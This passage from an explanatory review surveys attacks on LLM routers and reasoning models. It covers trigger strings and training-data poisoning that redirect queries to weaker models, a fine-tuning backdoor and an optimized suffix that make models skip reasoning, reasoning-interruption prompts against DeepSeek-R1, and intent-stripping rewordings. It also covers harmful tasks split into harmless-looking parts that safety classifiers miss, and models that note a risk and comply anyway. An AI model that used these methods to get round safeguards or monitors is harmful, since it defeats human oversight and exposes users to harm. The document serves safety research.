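Shafran and colleagues also reversed their search to look for strings with the lowest score. This table compares the two directions. "Down" is the share of strong-model queries that moved to the weak model.

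| Router | Open-ended questions, up / down | Exam questions, up / down | Mathematics, up / down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 100% / 24% | 90% / 9% | 98% / 48% |
| Matrix factorization | 100% / 67% | 78% / 77% | 100% / 78% |
| BERT | 100% / 29% | 100% / 50% | 100% / 80% |
| LLM | 73% / 1% | 95% / 5% | 94% / 4% |

On the LLM router, strings meant to send queries to the weak model instead moved 21% to 55% of the weak model's queries to the strong one. Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect on the exam questions, where the weak model's share fell from 50% to 32.5%. They suggest that adding a string makes a query look more complex, especially if the string contains rare words. That would also explain why the attacker who knew nothing about the router did better than the others at sending queries to the weak model, since readable openings add less apparent complexity than gibberish does.

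An experiment by Shafran and colleagues gives more evidence that readable text can suppress the switch, although it was meant to do the opposite. They put a plain instruction in front of each query, telling the router to treat it as complex. Routers only score instructions as part of the text, and these seldom pushed queries up reliably. On the mathematics problems, all four versions of the instruction made the matrix factorization router send the weak model every query that would otherwise have gone to the strong one, whereas strings optimized to downgrade queries moved 78%. On the BERT router, one version moved 95% of such queries down. In some cases, then, ordinary sentences can suppress the switch at least as well as optimized gibberish, even if the writer doesn't intend it.

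These attacks only add text to a query, leaving the problem that made it score high in its original words. The son asking for the bank letter would instead remove the words that raise the score. The experiments don't measure how well removing words works, but an attacker who can reword as well as add text should do at least as well as one who can only add it. The success rates for pushing queries down are therefore better read as results for these methods than as a limit on suppression.

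The two reasons for steering requests to a weaker model also require different attackers. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker who wants to lower the quality of someone else's answers can intercept the victim's query and alter it before it reaches the router. Anyone who can do that could also do worse things than send the query to a weaker model. A user who wants a harmful answer already controls the request.

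GPT-4o complied with 10% of the harmful prompts and Mixtral, the weaker model, with 76%, so sending more prompts to Mixtral can produce many more harmful answers. Against the matrix factorization router, strings based on the router's scores raised Mixtral's share of requests from 50% to 96% and the share of harmful answers from 43% to 73%. The 73% is almost exactly what the new mix of models would produce if each complied as often as before, so the strings seem to have changed only which model answered. On the other three routers, the increase was 14 percentage points or less. Short, plain requests were easier to redirect to the weaker model than requests already wrapped in a long jailbreak template, perhaps because the added text is a smaller part of a long prompt.

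### Harmful requests that go to the weak model anyway

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for harmful prompts at the median score of those prompts, so half went to the strong model before any attack. An operator would set the threshold on ordinary traffic, and many harmful requests would then go to the weak model even without an attack. Kassem and colleagues found that the matrix factorization router sent only 4% of 50 plain harmful requests to the strong model, the BERT router 8%, and the LLM router 48%, about the same as a random choice. Of two commercial routers from Amazon, the one that chose between two Llama models sent 69% to the stronger model, and the one that chose between two Claude models sent 10%.

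The thresholds in *RerouteGuard* fit this pattern. For the matrix factorization and BERT routers, the median harmful prompt scores lower than the median query in each of the three ordinary tests. A person with a harmful request may have little need for a trigger string on those two routers, because the request, like the bank letter, already looks easy.

Retraining can make this worse. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a router that rarely sends some type of query to a better model collects little evidence that the better model would help, so retraining repeats the mistake. An attacker might steer this loop by flooding the system with chosen queries, although the paper raises this only as a risk and does not demonstrate it. Lin and colleagues tested a related attack in which they changed the labels of 10% of the simple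 training queries and added a trigger phrase to them. Adding the phrase to simple queries then sent up to 98% of them to the strong model. They did not test whether the attack could send queries to the weak model instead.

### Safety routers and unfamiliar requests

A developer might respond by training a router to predict harm instead of difficulty. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested this idea on published results for 44 models and 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Their router uses the text of a request to predict how likely each model is to give a harmful answer, then picks the model with the lowest predicted risk. The obvious alternative is to send every request to the one model that is safest on average.

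How the router compares with a fixed model depends on how that model is chosen. Some evaluations choose it from the same test results they use to compare it with the router, but an operator has to choose it beforehand, from earlier data. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer when the test requests came from categories absent from the training data.

| Models to choose from | Fixed model, picked with hindsight | Fixed model, picked beforehand | Router |
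|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router looks harmful at every size when compared with the hindsight choice, but it is slightly better on average than the fixed policy, which an operator could really use. Almost none of this improvement comes from analyzing individual requests. A setting controls how much the router relies on the request and how much on each model's average risk, and tuning on the training data nearly always reduced the request's weight to zero. In 82% to 91% of the test runs, the router sent every request to the same model that the fixed policy had picked. Its average advantage came from the remaining runs, where it mostly used a different single model.

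The same router does much better on familiar categories. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, so that every category could appear in training, the router beat the hindsight choice by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points. It can then learn which models are weak on, say, copyright requests, and avoid those models when it recognizes such a request. The probability that it ranks a harmful outcome above a harmless one fell from 86% on familiar categories to 65% on unfamiliar ones (chance is 50%). The router evidently uses its cues mainly to recognize the category. An attacker could exploit this without a special string by sending a request unlike the training data, but the experiment used ordinary changes of category and did not include such an attacker.

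The size of the effect is uncertain. The penalty for choosing the fixed model beforehand was large on this dataset, but only three of the paper's seven datasets met the test that Bhatti and Vaddina set in advance. With all 44 models, the penalty was 11.3 percentage points when a request counted as harmful if either of two AI judges classified it that way, and 1.2 points when only one of the judges was used.

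*False Floors* also includes an attacker who forces some share of requests onto the cheap model in a system that normally tries that model first and escalates if necessary. Bhatti and Vaddina assume that the attacker can do this, citing *RerouteGuard* as motivation, and do not run the attack. Their conclusion that the system is then only as safe as its cheap model follows from this assumption, so it adds no evidence that routers can be forced to choose a weaker model. *RerouteGuard* measured this directly and found rates of 6% to 92%. The attack Bhatti and Vaddina do run targets a model's recognition of planted instructions, after the router has made its choice.

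A router that decides once, from the first request, is limited in tasks where an agent encounters a malicious instruction only later, in the output of a tool. Bhatti and Vaddina calculate that even a perfect router would reduce harm on these tasks by at most two percentage points. One of the models was already almost perfectly safe on them, which left little room for improvement.

### From a choice of models to a choice of modes

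Most of the detailed success rates come from open research routers that choose between two models, and Shafran and colleagues' tests of commercial routers date from 2024. Zhang and colleagues mention reports of attacks on GPT-5's router but tested only four open routers. A private router with different training data, or one that also uses the earlier conversation, might be easier or harder to fool.

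Switching between models also differs from switching between modes of one model. GPT-4o and Mixtral come from different companies and had different safety training, and neither has a slow mode. The rise in harmful answers from 43% to 73% therefore measures the effect of replacing GPT-4o with Mixtral, not the effect of removing reasoning. Two modes of one model share the same weights, so the difference in safety between them could be much smaller. The test closest to a mode switch used NotDiamond with o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, as the strong model. The adversarial strings moved 13% to 16% of the weak model's queries up to o1-mini and 3% to 6% of o1-mini's queries down to the weak model, although the attack was designed only to move queries up.

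Methods for attacking routers may not carry over to models that decide for themselves whether to reason. Searching for a trigger string requires a score to optimize, and these models don't provide one, although an attacker can count their reasoning tokens. But because these models follow instructions, a plain request to think less can work on them directly, while a router would only score the request as text.

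## Experiments that make a reasoning model cut its reasoning short

The simplest way to suppress reasoning is to ask the model for less of it. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this attack, which they call "Think Less", on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview.

### Asking for less reasoning

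Each prompt contained a mathematics problem and a marked stretch of text that the models were told to ignore. The attacker could write anything in that stretch and wanted the model to give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. In the ordinary version of the attack, he fills the stretch with examples that have the same kind of wrong answer, and the model may continue the pattern. Zaremba and colleagues used 64 examples, enough to mislead both models when they reasoned very little. The researchers then added a prompt that human testers had found to reduce reasoning, and compared the attack with and without it at several levels of reasoning effort.

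The added prompt made the attack much more successful on o1-mini but had a weaker effect on o1-preview. It also shortened o1-mini's reasoning more than o1-preview's, which suggests that the attack works by reducing reasoning and not just by adding persuasive text. But that evidence comes from only two models, and Zaremba and colleagues point out that other prompts might fool o1-preview. The requested effort was the same with and without the added prompt, so the attacker's text partly overrode the setting on o1-mini.

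Most of the paper's other attacks left the reasoning about the same length, and a few made it longer, so they didn't work by suppressing reasoning. A provider could still respond by asking for more reasoning, which made many of these attacks less successful. Think Less is visible to the provider, who can flag responses with unusually little reasoning.

OpenAI has since replaced both models, and the effect may be larger or smaller on its current models. The wording of a prompt can still make some current models, such as Claude, reason less often.

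### Why an empty reasoning block works

Many open reasoning models use a fixed output format: an opening marker, the reasoning, a closing marker, and then the answer. A language model continues whatever text comes before, so if its reply already begins with both markers and nothing between them, it will most likely continue with an answer.

In *To Think or Not to Think*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues call this the "unthinking vulnerability". They demonstrated it by editing the chat template, which turns a conversation into the text a model reads, so that every reply began with an empty reasoning block. On AIME24, seven open models skipped their reasoning on 90% to 100% of the problems. Their output became about 80% shorter, and their accuracy fell by about the same proportion.

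Only a model's operator can edit its template, so an outside attacker has to make the model write the closing marker itself. Typing the markers into the request rarely works. Zhu and colleagues instructed models to answer directly and begin with an empty reasoning block, which succeeded only 2.5% of the time on one model and 3.4% on another. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt, half of them without reasoning, never succeeded. These models have learned to reason on every request, which probably explains why asking them to stop has so little effect.

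### Breaking of Thought

Zhu and colleagues found two ways to make a reasoning model cut its reasoning short, which they call Breaking of Thought. One adds a backdoor during fine-tuning, and the other uses a suffix that the attacker optimizes for a finished model.

To install the backdoor, they fine-tuned each of the eight models on 400 examples. In 40% of these, the question ended with a trigger and the response had an empty reasoning block; the rest had full reasoning. Training the smallest model took about five minutes on one graphics card. After training, the trigger made the models skip their reasoning on 98% to 100% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on 90% to 100% of those in AIME24. Without the trigger, the models still reasoned on at least 96% of problems, so someone testing a tampered model would be unlikely to notice the backdoor.

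The main experiment used a short, everyday question as the trigger. If an attacker distributed a model with such a trigger, users could activate it themselves by typing a common phrase, so the attacker wouldn't need access to their requests. Random tokens also worked as a trigger but are easier to notice.

The second method leaves the model unchanged. For a problem *x*, the attacker looks for a suffix *s* that minimizes

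*L*(*s*) = −log π(empty reasoning block | *x* followed by *s*),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to starting its reply in that way. The search begins with ten exclamation marks. In each round, it uses the model's weights to work out which replacement tokens look promising at each position, tests 512 altered suffixes and keeps the best. It stops when the model begins its reply with the empty block, or after 512 rounds. The smallest model needed about 8 rounds on MATH-500 and one of the largest needed 170.

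With a separate suffix for each problem, the attack succeeded on 86% to 100% of MATH-500 problems and 73% to 100% of AIME24 problems, depending on the model. The table shows how the attack changed accuracy for six of the eight models. The accuracies under attack are calculated from the relative losses that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Model | MATH-500, normal | With trigger | With suffix | AIME24, normal | With trigger | With suffix |
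|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 85% | 66% | 50% | 32% | 7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93% | 67% | 56% | 57% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 95% | 63% | 64% | 67% | 7% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 97% | 70% | 71% | 69% | 17% | 27% |
| Marco-o1-7B | 72% | 17% | 43% | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 95% | 67% | 48% | 73% | 13% | 10% |

AIME24 has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but removing the reasoning stage clearly did more damage there than on the easier MATH-500. Without it, most of the models still solved half to two thirds of the MATH-500 problems but lost most of their accuracy on AIME24. Suppressing reasoning on an easy request may therefore have almost no effect.

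Confusion caused by the gibberish in a suffix can't explain most of the loss, because the backdoor caused similar damage with an ordinary question as its trigger. The gibberish might still confuse a model in ways unrelated to reasoning.

A suffix also works on problems it wasn't optimized for. Zhu and colleagues optimized one on ten MATH-500 problems and added it to the other 490, where it succeeded 92% to 98% of the time on four DeepSeek models. Suffixes developed on two of these models succeeded on 75% to 94% of MATH-500 problems when used on another model in the same family. Zhu and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but the attacker already knows a lot about the target, because models in a family share their markers and are built in similar ways. They say the attack can't currently be used on closed models such as o1, because outsiders don't know which markers those models use.

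A week after releasing R1, DeepSeek changed its template to start every reply with the opening marker, which was meant to force the model to reason. But an attacker can make the model produce the closing marker instead. With the new template, the backdoor succeeded 99% of the time on the 1.5B model, and the suffix succeeded 100%.

Some defences check a model's reasoning for signs of manipulation. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) notes that these checks can't detect this attack, because there is no reasoning to examine.

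### Empty answers from DeepSeek-R1

A separate fault makes DeepSeek-R1 reason and then return no answer. Cui, Cai and Wang (2025) studied this "thinking-stopped" fault in *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack*, having identified it with Bryan Hooi in an earlier paper that year. The attacker gives R1 an arithmetic problem, copies the reasoning it produces and sends that text back as a new prompt. R1 often responds with more reasoning and an empty answer.

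Earlier attacks used long word problems and sometimes needed more than 5,000 tokens. Cui and colleagues showed that plain arithmetic problems were enough. They collected 100 attack prompts, 25 for each of the four arithmetic operations, and needed only 1.25 searches on average to find one that worked. Another language model then shortened the prompts to about 60% of their length. The shortened subtraction prompts produced an empty answer in 65% of tests, more often than the originals, but shortening made the multiplication and division prompts less effective.

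These tests used the attack text alone, but in a real attack it would normally be attached to someone else's request. In *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, Cui and Zuo (2025) put an ordinary request in front of a version they had cut to 723 tokens, and the attack no longer worked. They concluded that the attack needs a longer text under realistic conditions.

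Cui and colleagues thought that R1 was writing its closing marker too early. They suggested that the software then recorded the answer as reasoning, leaving nothing to put in the answer field. Cui and Zuo tested this explanation and found that the closing marker was in fact missing:

- If the recorded reasoning were really the answer, a cap on the length of the answer should have shortened it. The cap had almost no effect.
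- When they asked R1 to continue from the recorded reasoning, it wrote nothing more. When they added the closing marker first, it wrote a normal answer.

With this fault, the slow mode runs and the customer pays for it, but the model stops before giving an answer. Breaking of Thought, by contrast, suppresses the reasoning itself. The fault is a failure of availability, and a program can easily detect it by checking for an empty response and then try again. Skipped reasoning is harder to detect, because a wrong answer looks like any other answer and an unsafe one may be exactly what the user wanted. The fault also seems to depend on small details of formatting, since Cui and colleagues could prevent it effectively by starting the model's reply with a single space.

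Cui and Zuo built a different attack that does make R1 write the closing marker early. It needs only 109 tokens of planted text, which also contains a vague cryptography problem to keep the model reasoning for as long as possible. The software treats everything after the marker as the answer, but the model keeps reasoning, so its reasoning ends up in the answer field and can fill it up to the cap.

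The tests used 50 questions from each of three sets, covering general knowledge and mathematics. Under the best conditions for the attack, the answer field lacked the correct answer in 96% of cases on average. A lower cap made the attack more effective because the reasoning filled the available space sooner. In most cases the model recorded fewer than 50 reasoning tokens, because it reasoned at length outside the section meant for it. A monitor that counted only those tokens would wrongly indicate that the attack had suppressed the reasoning.

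The attacker also has to know which marker a service uses. The marker that worked on DeepSeek's official service had no effect on R1 as hosted by Tencent Yuanbao and Volcano Engine, where a different one worked. Both studies tested only R1, so their results may not apply to DeepSeek's later models.

### Reasoning that continues in the fast mode

Suppression may be less complete than it looks, because hybrid models, which have a fast mode and a slow mode, often still reason in the visible answer when the user selects the fast one. The table gives the average output length and accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

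| Problems | Qwen3-8B, slow mode | Qwen3-8B, fast mode | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no slow mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,384 tokens, 93% | 958 tokens, 83% | 703 tokens, 60% |
| AIME24 | 11,394 tokens, 63% | 4,062 tokens, 24% | 1,729 tokens, 7% |
| GPQA | 7,451 tokens, 59% | 1,365 tokens, 48% | 775 tokens, 30% |

The two models belong to different generations, so the newer one may just be better at mathematics and science. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained several versions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that training on long reasoning changed its answers even in fast mode. On MATH-500, the version trained only on direct answers averaged 430 tokens and got 53% right. A version trained on a mixture of direct answers and long reasoning averaged 2,971 tokens in fast mode and got 77% right.

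Better training reduces this leakage, and so does changing the model's structure. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang and colleagues gave each mode its own weights in part of every layer. Compared with a Qwen3-4B that had the usual structure and the same training data, this cut the average fast-mode answer on AIME24 from 8,665 tokens to 4,101. Words such as "wait" and "hmm" fell from 6.0 per answer to 0.35. Accuracy still rose from 35% to 45%, so a fast mode's accuracy doesn't depend only on leaked reasoning.

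In Wang and colleagues' design, the last mode marker in the input selects the weights for the whole reply, so an attacker who could insert a marker after the user's own would control the mode. Wang and colleagues did not test the design against attackers.

Leakage weakens suppression attacks more in some models than in others. The optimized Breaking of Thought suffix cut DeepSeek-R1-7B's average output on AIME24 from about 12,000 tokens to 1,100, and the model solved 13% of the problems. Qwen3-8B in its ordinary fast mode wrote nearly four times as much as DeepSeek did under attack and solved 24%. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that Breaking of Thought removes more reasoning than a hybrid model's fast mode.

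Leaked reasoning also may not help with morally serious requests, which the leakage experiments do not include. Someone solving an equation can notice a mistake halfway through and correct it in the visible answer, but a model that starts writing the bank letter straight away has little reason to stop and ask whether the mother understands what she is signing.

### Effects on safety

Most of these experiments did not measure safety. The experiments on Breaking of Thought and on leakage measured accuracy and length, and the main tests of the DeepSeek-R1 fault measured whether a usable answer appeared. Think Less comes closer to measuring safety, because its attack succeeds when a model follows text despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore it, but the result was only a wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

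A user gains nothing by making his own mathematics answers worse, but he could benefit from suppressing reasoning if the fast mode would answer a request that the slow mode would refuse. The defensive part of Zhu and colleagues' study provides some evidence of the opposite.

A second model, GPT-4o-mini, monitored the four DeepSeek models. If a request looked unsafe, the monitor inserted an empty reasoning block so that the DeepSeek model answered immediately. Otherwise, it checked the model's reasoning every 200 tokens and ended the reasoning if it became risky. The table shows the share of responses to StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, that an automated judge classified as harmful.

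| Model | Normal reasoning | Reasoning cut short by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 81% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 39% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 35% | 0.3% |

The monitor only inserted markers, and the refusals came from the models themselves. An attacker who suppressed one of these models' reasoning on similar requests might therefore have received more refusals. The result may not hold for a model whose developers trained it to consider safety while reasoning. It also involves requests that the monitor could recognize as harmful, either from their wording or from the reasoning that followed, whereas the bank letter looks harmless. Still, it shows that removing a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily make the model less safe.

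Results on planted instructions are also mixed. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) found that with reasoning switched off in Qwen3 and GLM-4.5, some forms of attack worked about as well as before and others worked much less often.

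## Tests of whether longer reasoning catches harmful requests that look routine

Keeping a model from reasoning does harm only if reasoning would have led to a better answer. Suppose the son rewords his request for a letter to the bank and the model writes it. The wording may have kept the model in the fast mode, when a little reasoning would have been enough for it to notice that his mother cannot understand what she is signing. Or the model may have reasoned at length, accepted his account of the paperwork and written the letter anyway. A better deliberation trigger would help only in the first case, by starting the missing reasoning. Researchers can measure how often reasoning helps by giving models harmful requests and varying how much the models reason.

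### Human testers at five levels of effort

Some of the best evidence that more reasoning helps comes from OpenAI. Zaremba and colleagues had 40 red-teamers, people who try to make a model break its rules, attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort. Without knowing which level they faced, the testers had to find 20 prompts at each level that made the model violate OpenAI's policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism or self-harm. Expert judges evaluated the results. The researchers then tried each level on the 80 prompts that had worked at the other four.

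| Reasoning effort | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Raising effort from the lowest level to the highest roughly doubled the work of finding an attack, but a tester at the highest level still succeeded about once in 23 attempts. With only 20 successes per level, the small differences between levels 2, 3 and 4 are not meaningful. The last row probably overstates the benefit a little, because the lowest level may have had the harder test. It was tested on prompts that had worked against higher levels, while the highest level was tested on prompts that had worked against lower ones.

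At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a median amount. Zaremba and colleagues think the model was stuck in unproductive loops in those 5% of cases, but difficult attacks could also have caused both the long reasoning and the failures.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran a similar test on 12 open models. They set the reasoning length, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker when a model reached the limit, or the word "Wait" when it tried to stop early. Longer reasoning made the models better at ignoring instructions planted in a document. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of them at the shortest length and 75% at the longest. It also got better at protecting a secret in its prompt. But longer reasoning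 made little difference on plainly harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how clear the rule is. In the tests with planted instructions, the prompt told the model not to follow any other instructions in the data, and a model with more room to reason could keep returning to it. Harmful requests like the bank letter usually come with no such rule, so the model has to judge for itself.

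### Removing the stated intent

Zaremba and colleagues also tested an automated attacker, a small reasoning model that was given a harmful request and up to 25 attempts to get relevant information from the target model. After each failure, the attacker received a description of the target's behaviour and used it to plan the next attempt. It consistently succeeded within a few attempts, and letting the target reason for longer hardly helped.

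Early on, the attacker usually tried removing the stated bad intent. In one case, a question about hiding suicide plans from crisis helplines became a request for an educational comparison of privacy technologies. An automated grader compared the answer with the original question and counted it as a success for the attacker, because the information was relevant to both requests. Explaining privacy technology doesn't break OpenAI's policies, so Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between the grader and the policies, not to a failure of the model.

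This explanation is plausible, and it would account for the different result with human testers, whose attacks counted only if the answer violated a policy. It also fits the tests with unambiguous rules, where the same kind of automated attacker did worse as the target reasoned more. But Zaremba and colleagues support it with examples and do not report how many of the successful rewordings complied with the policies, so some may have been genuine failures by the target model. An answer that complies with the policy can still do harm, for example by giving privacy advice to someone who wants it for a dangerous purpose.

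The researchers also put harmful requests into the past tense, so that a question about how to plagiarize without being caught became one about how people used to do it. Combined with a long list of examples of compliance, this worked up to 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the original wording, and more reasoning did not seem to help. Such answers are hard to grade, however, and the researchers found nothing illegal in one that the grader had marked as a failure.

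The son's reworded letter still contains evidence that careful reasoning could use. The automated test does not separate rewordings that keep such evidence from those that remove it, so its results are of little use in judging whether longer reasoning would catch the letter.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Hybrid models let researchers compare the same model with reasoning on and off. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts designed to get past safety training. All three gave more harmful answers with reasoning on, as judged by another model.

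| Model | Harmful answers, reasoning off | Harmful answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

Mao and colleagues also found that in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analyzed (93.7% for DeepSeek-R1), the model identified the risk in its reasoning but answered anyway. In more than half of these cases, the model treated a warning or disclaimer as enough to make the answer acceptable. In most of the others, it reinterpreted the request as innocent, for instance by supposing that the user was a student. A model could make the same mistakes with the bank letter. It might note the mother's dementia, assume that the son is a devoted carer, and add a line recommending legal advice.

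Mao and colleagues call this "self-jailbreak", but the name may overstate the role of reasoning. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B still answered 30.9% of the prompts harmfully, so many of the slow mode's harmful answers might have appeared without reasoning. The analysis does show that, on these prompts, the problem was not usually a disguise that hid the harm from the slow mode.

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, got a different result for models of similar size. They tested the Qwen3 family with and without reasoning on 1,128 harmful queries, balanced by topic and severity. Reasoning made the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) less safe. It made the mid-sized models safer, with more refusals and less usable harmful detail, but raised the risk again in the largest (235 billion parameters). Gao and colleagues attribute the increase in the largest model to a tendency to help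 with everything, which leads it to treat malicious goals as reasonable assumptions.

The type of prompt may explain the disagreement over mid-sized models. A WildJailbreak prompt often supplies an excuse for answering, and longer reasoning gives the model more opportunity to adopt it, whereas a harmful query without an excuse gives the model less basis for justifying an answer. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) offers some support for this. Yang tested several established jailbreak methods on small Qwen3 models, and nearly all of them worked better with reasoning on. For example, optimized suffixes succeeded against Qwen3-8B on 13% of one set of harmful requests with reasoning off and 26% with it on. But the two studies also used different judges and measures from Gao and colleagues, so the type of prompt may not fully explain the disagreement.

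On newer commercial models, the choice of mode seems to matter less. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared the modes of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models, and found that each model's refusal rate changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Reasoning did change how Qwen3-32B refused. It gave a bare refusal 18.3% of the time with reasoning off and 8.9% with it on, when it also cited ethical reasons more often. An overall rate can hide opposite changes on individual requests, but an attacker would gain little on average by suppressing reasoning in these models for requests like those in the study.

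### How early the model settles on a refusal

One possible reason for the small differences is that whether a model refuses or complies is largely determined before it starts to reason. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this on four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would refuse, using its internal state at the first reasoning token. Given one request that the model later refused and one that it answered, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. A classifier given only the text of that first token did little better than chance.

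They also cut the reasoning off at various points and generated eight responses from each one. Even when only the first 20% of the reasoning remained, responses from the same point usually agreed on whether to refuse. The later text often looked like deliberation but had little effect. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning traces switched at least once between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the outcome.

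Ri and colleagues acknowledge that early predictability is not a fault in itself, because many requests are clear enough to decide at once. A more direct test compared 32 responses with reasoning and 32 without for each request. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the set of requests. Where it changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three models became more willing to answer both kinds, while gpt-oss-20B refused more of both. Reasoning thus changed how cautious the models were but did not make them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

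*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that frontier models' reasoning seldom moved towards harmful content, but when it did, the final answer tended to become more harmful too.

If this holds for disguised requests, protecting the trigger helps less than it seems to. The wording that leads the trigger to classify the bank letter as routine may also push the model towards compliance before the slow mode has produced any text. However, Ri and colleagues tested only open models of moderate size, and most of their requests did not need the kind of inference that the letter does. The few changes of direction in the reasoning that affected the outcome nearly always moved it the way the text suggested, so the reasoning could change the decision.

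### Reasoning in a detector of harmful requests

A provider could also have a separate model reason about whether each request is harmful. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, such a detector must rarely raise false alarms to be practical. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama-3-8B trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved its overall accuracy. But when they set the threshold so that at most 1% of safe texts triggered an alarm, the detector caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

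Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. At its default threshold, the reasoning detector would catch 769 of them but also flag about 153,000 harmless requests. At the 1% threshold, it would catch 138 harmful requests and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Without reasoning, the detector would catch 400 with the same number of false alarms.

Reasoning has this effect because it makes the detector too confident. In one case, the estimated probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning continued. False alarms tend to have middling scores when the detector doesn't reason, so a stricter threshold removes many of them. Reasoning pushes the scores of both false and correct alarms near 100%, where no threshold can separate them. Combining the scores from both modes recovered much of the benefit of each, so the problem is using the reasoned score alone.

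### When the attacker can read the reasoning

The benefits that Wu and colleagues found depend on judging only the final answer. If the attacker can also read the reasoning, harmful text there may be as useful to him as harmful text in the answer, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to appear. Wu and colleagues put this formally. If every token has a probability of at least *p* of being harmful, given the text before it, the probability that at least one of *L* tokens is harmful is at least

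1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

If *p* is one in 10,000, an invented figure, this gives a risk of about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Assuming a fixed minimum risk is too strong, because a model whose reasoning has already settled on a refusal may continue for a long time without producing anything harmful. Even without that assumption, the risk can't fall as the visible text gets longer, because harmful text that has already appeared stays there.

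Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for signs that a model was following planted instructions. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases without such signs fell from about 90% at 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% at 16,000. The models' safety scores on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%. Some of the decline may come from adding "Wait" each time a model tried to stop, which could prompt it to reconsider a refusal.

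How much harmful text in the reasoning matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants instructions in a document usually needs the model to act on them, so the text alone does him little good. But a user with a harmful request can copy what he needs from the reasoning. If the model drafts the bank letter while reasoning and then decides not to provide it, the son can still use the draft.

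Hiding the raw reasoning, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, is not a complete solution. In a public contest cited by Wu and colleagues, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can use tools while it reasons may also do harm before it reaches an answer. In a simulation of this, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls in 100% of cases when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, but in about 87% when the limit was 8,000.

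### Splitting a request into harmless-looking parts

An attacker can also divide a harmful task into several requests, so that none of them contains enough to raise suspicion. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally defines such a split as requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ that together are enough to achieve the attacker's harmful goal *h*, although no single one is. The son might ask for a standard letter giving a relative control of an account in one conversation, and how to explain paperwork to a parent with dementia in another, both of which many honest carers need.

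Splitting a request removes the cue from each part instead of disguising it. Reasoning longer about the standard letter would not help, because the request doesn't indicate who will sign it. Neither the slow mode nor a trigger that processes one request at a time therefore has anything to detect.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, such as stealing data or altering audit records, and had a language model split each into an average of six parts. The model sometimes kept a harmful value, such as a false date, out of the request that used it. Three safety classifiers that saw the parts one at a time labelled about 97% of them harmless. If flags were independent, all six parts of a task would pass about 83% of the time. Leading agents refused most of the whole tasks but far fewer of the parts, and often completed the harmful task.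 Kothamasu and colleagues note that attackers have already split up harmful tasks in a real espionage campaign.

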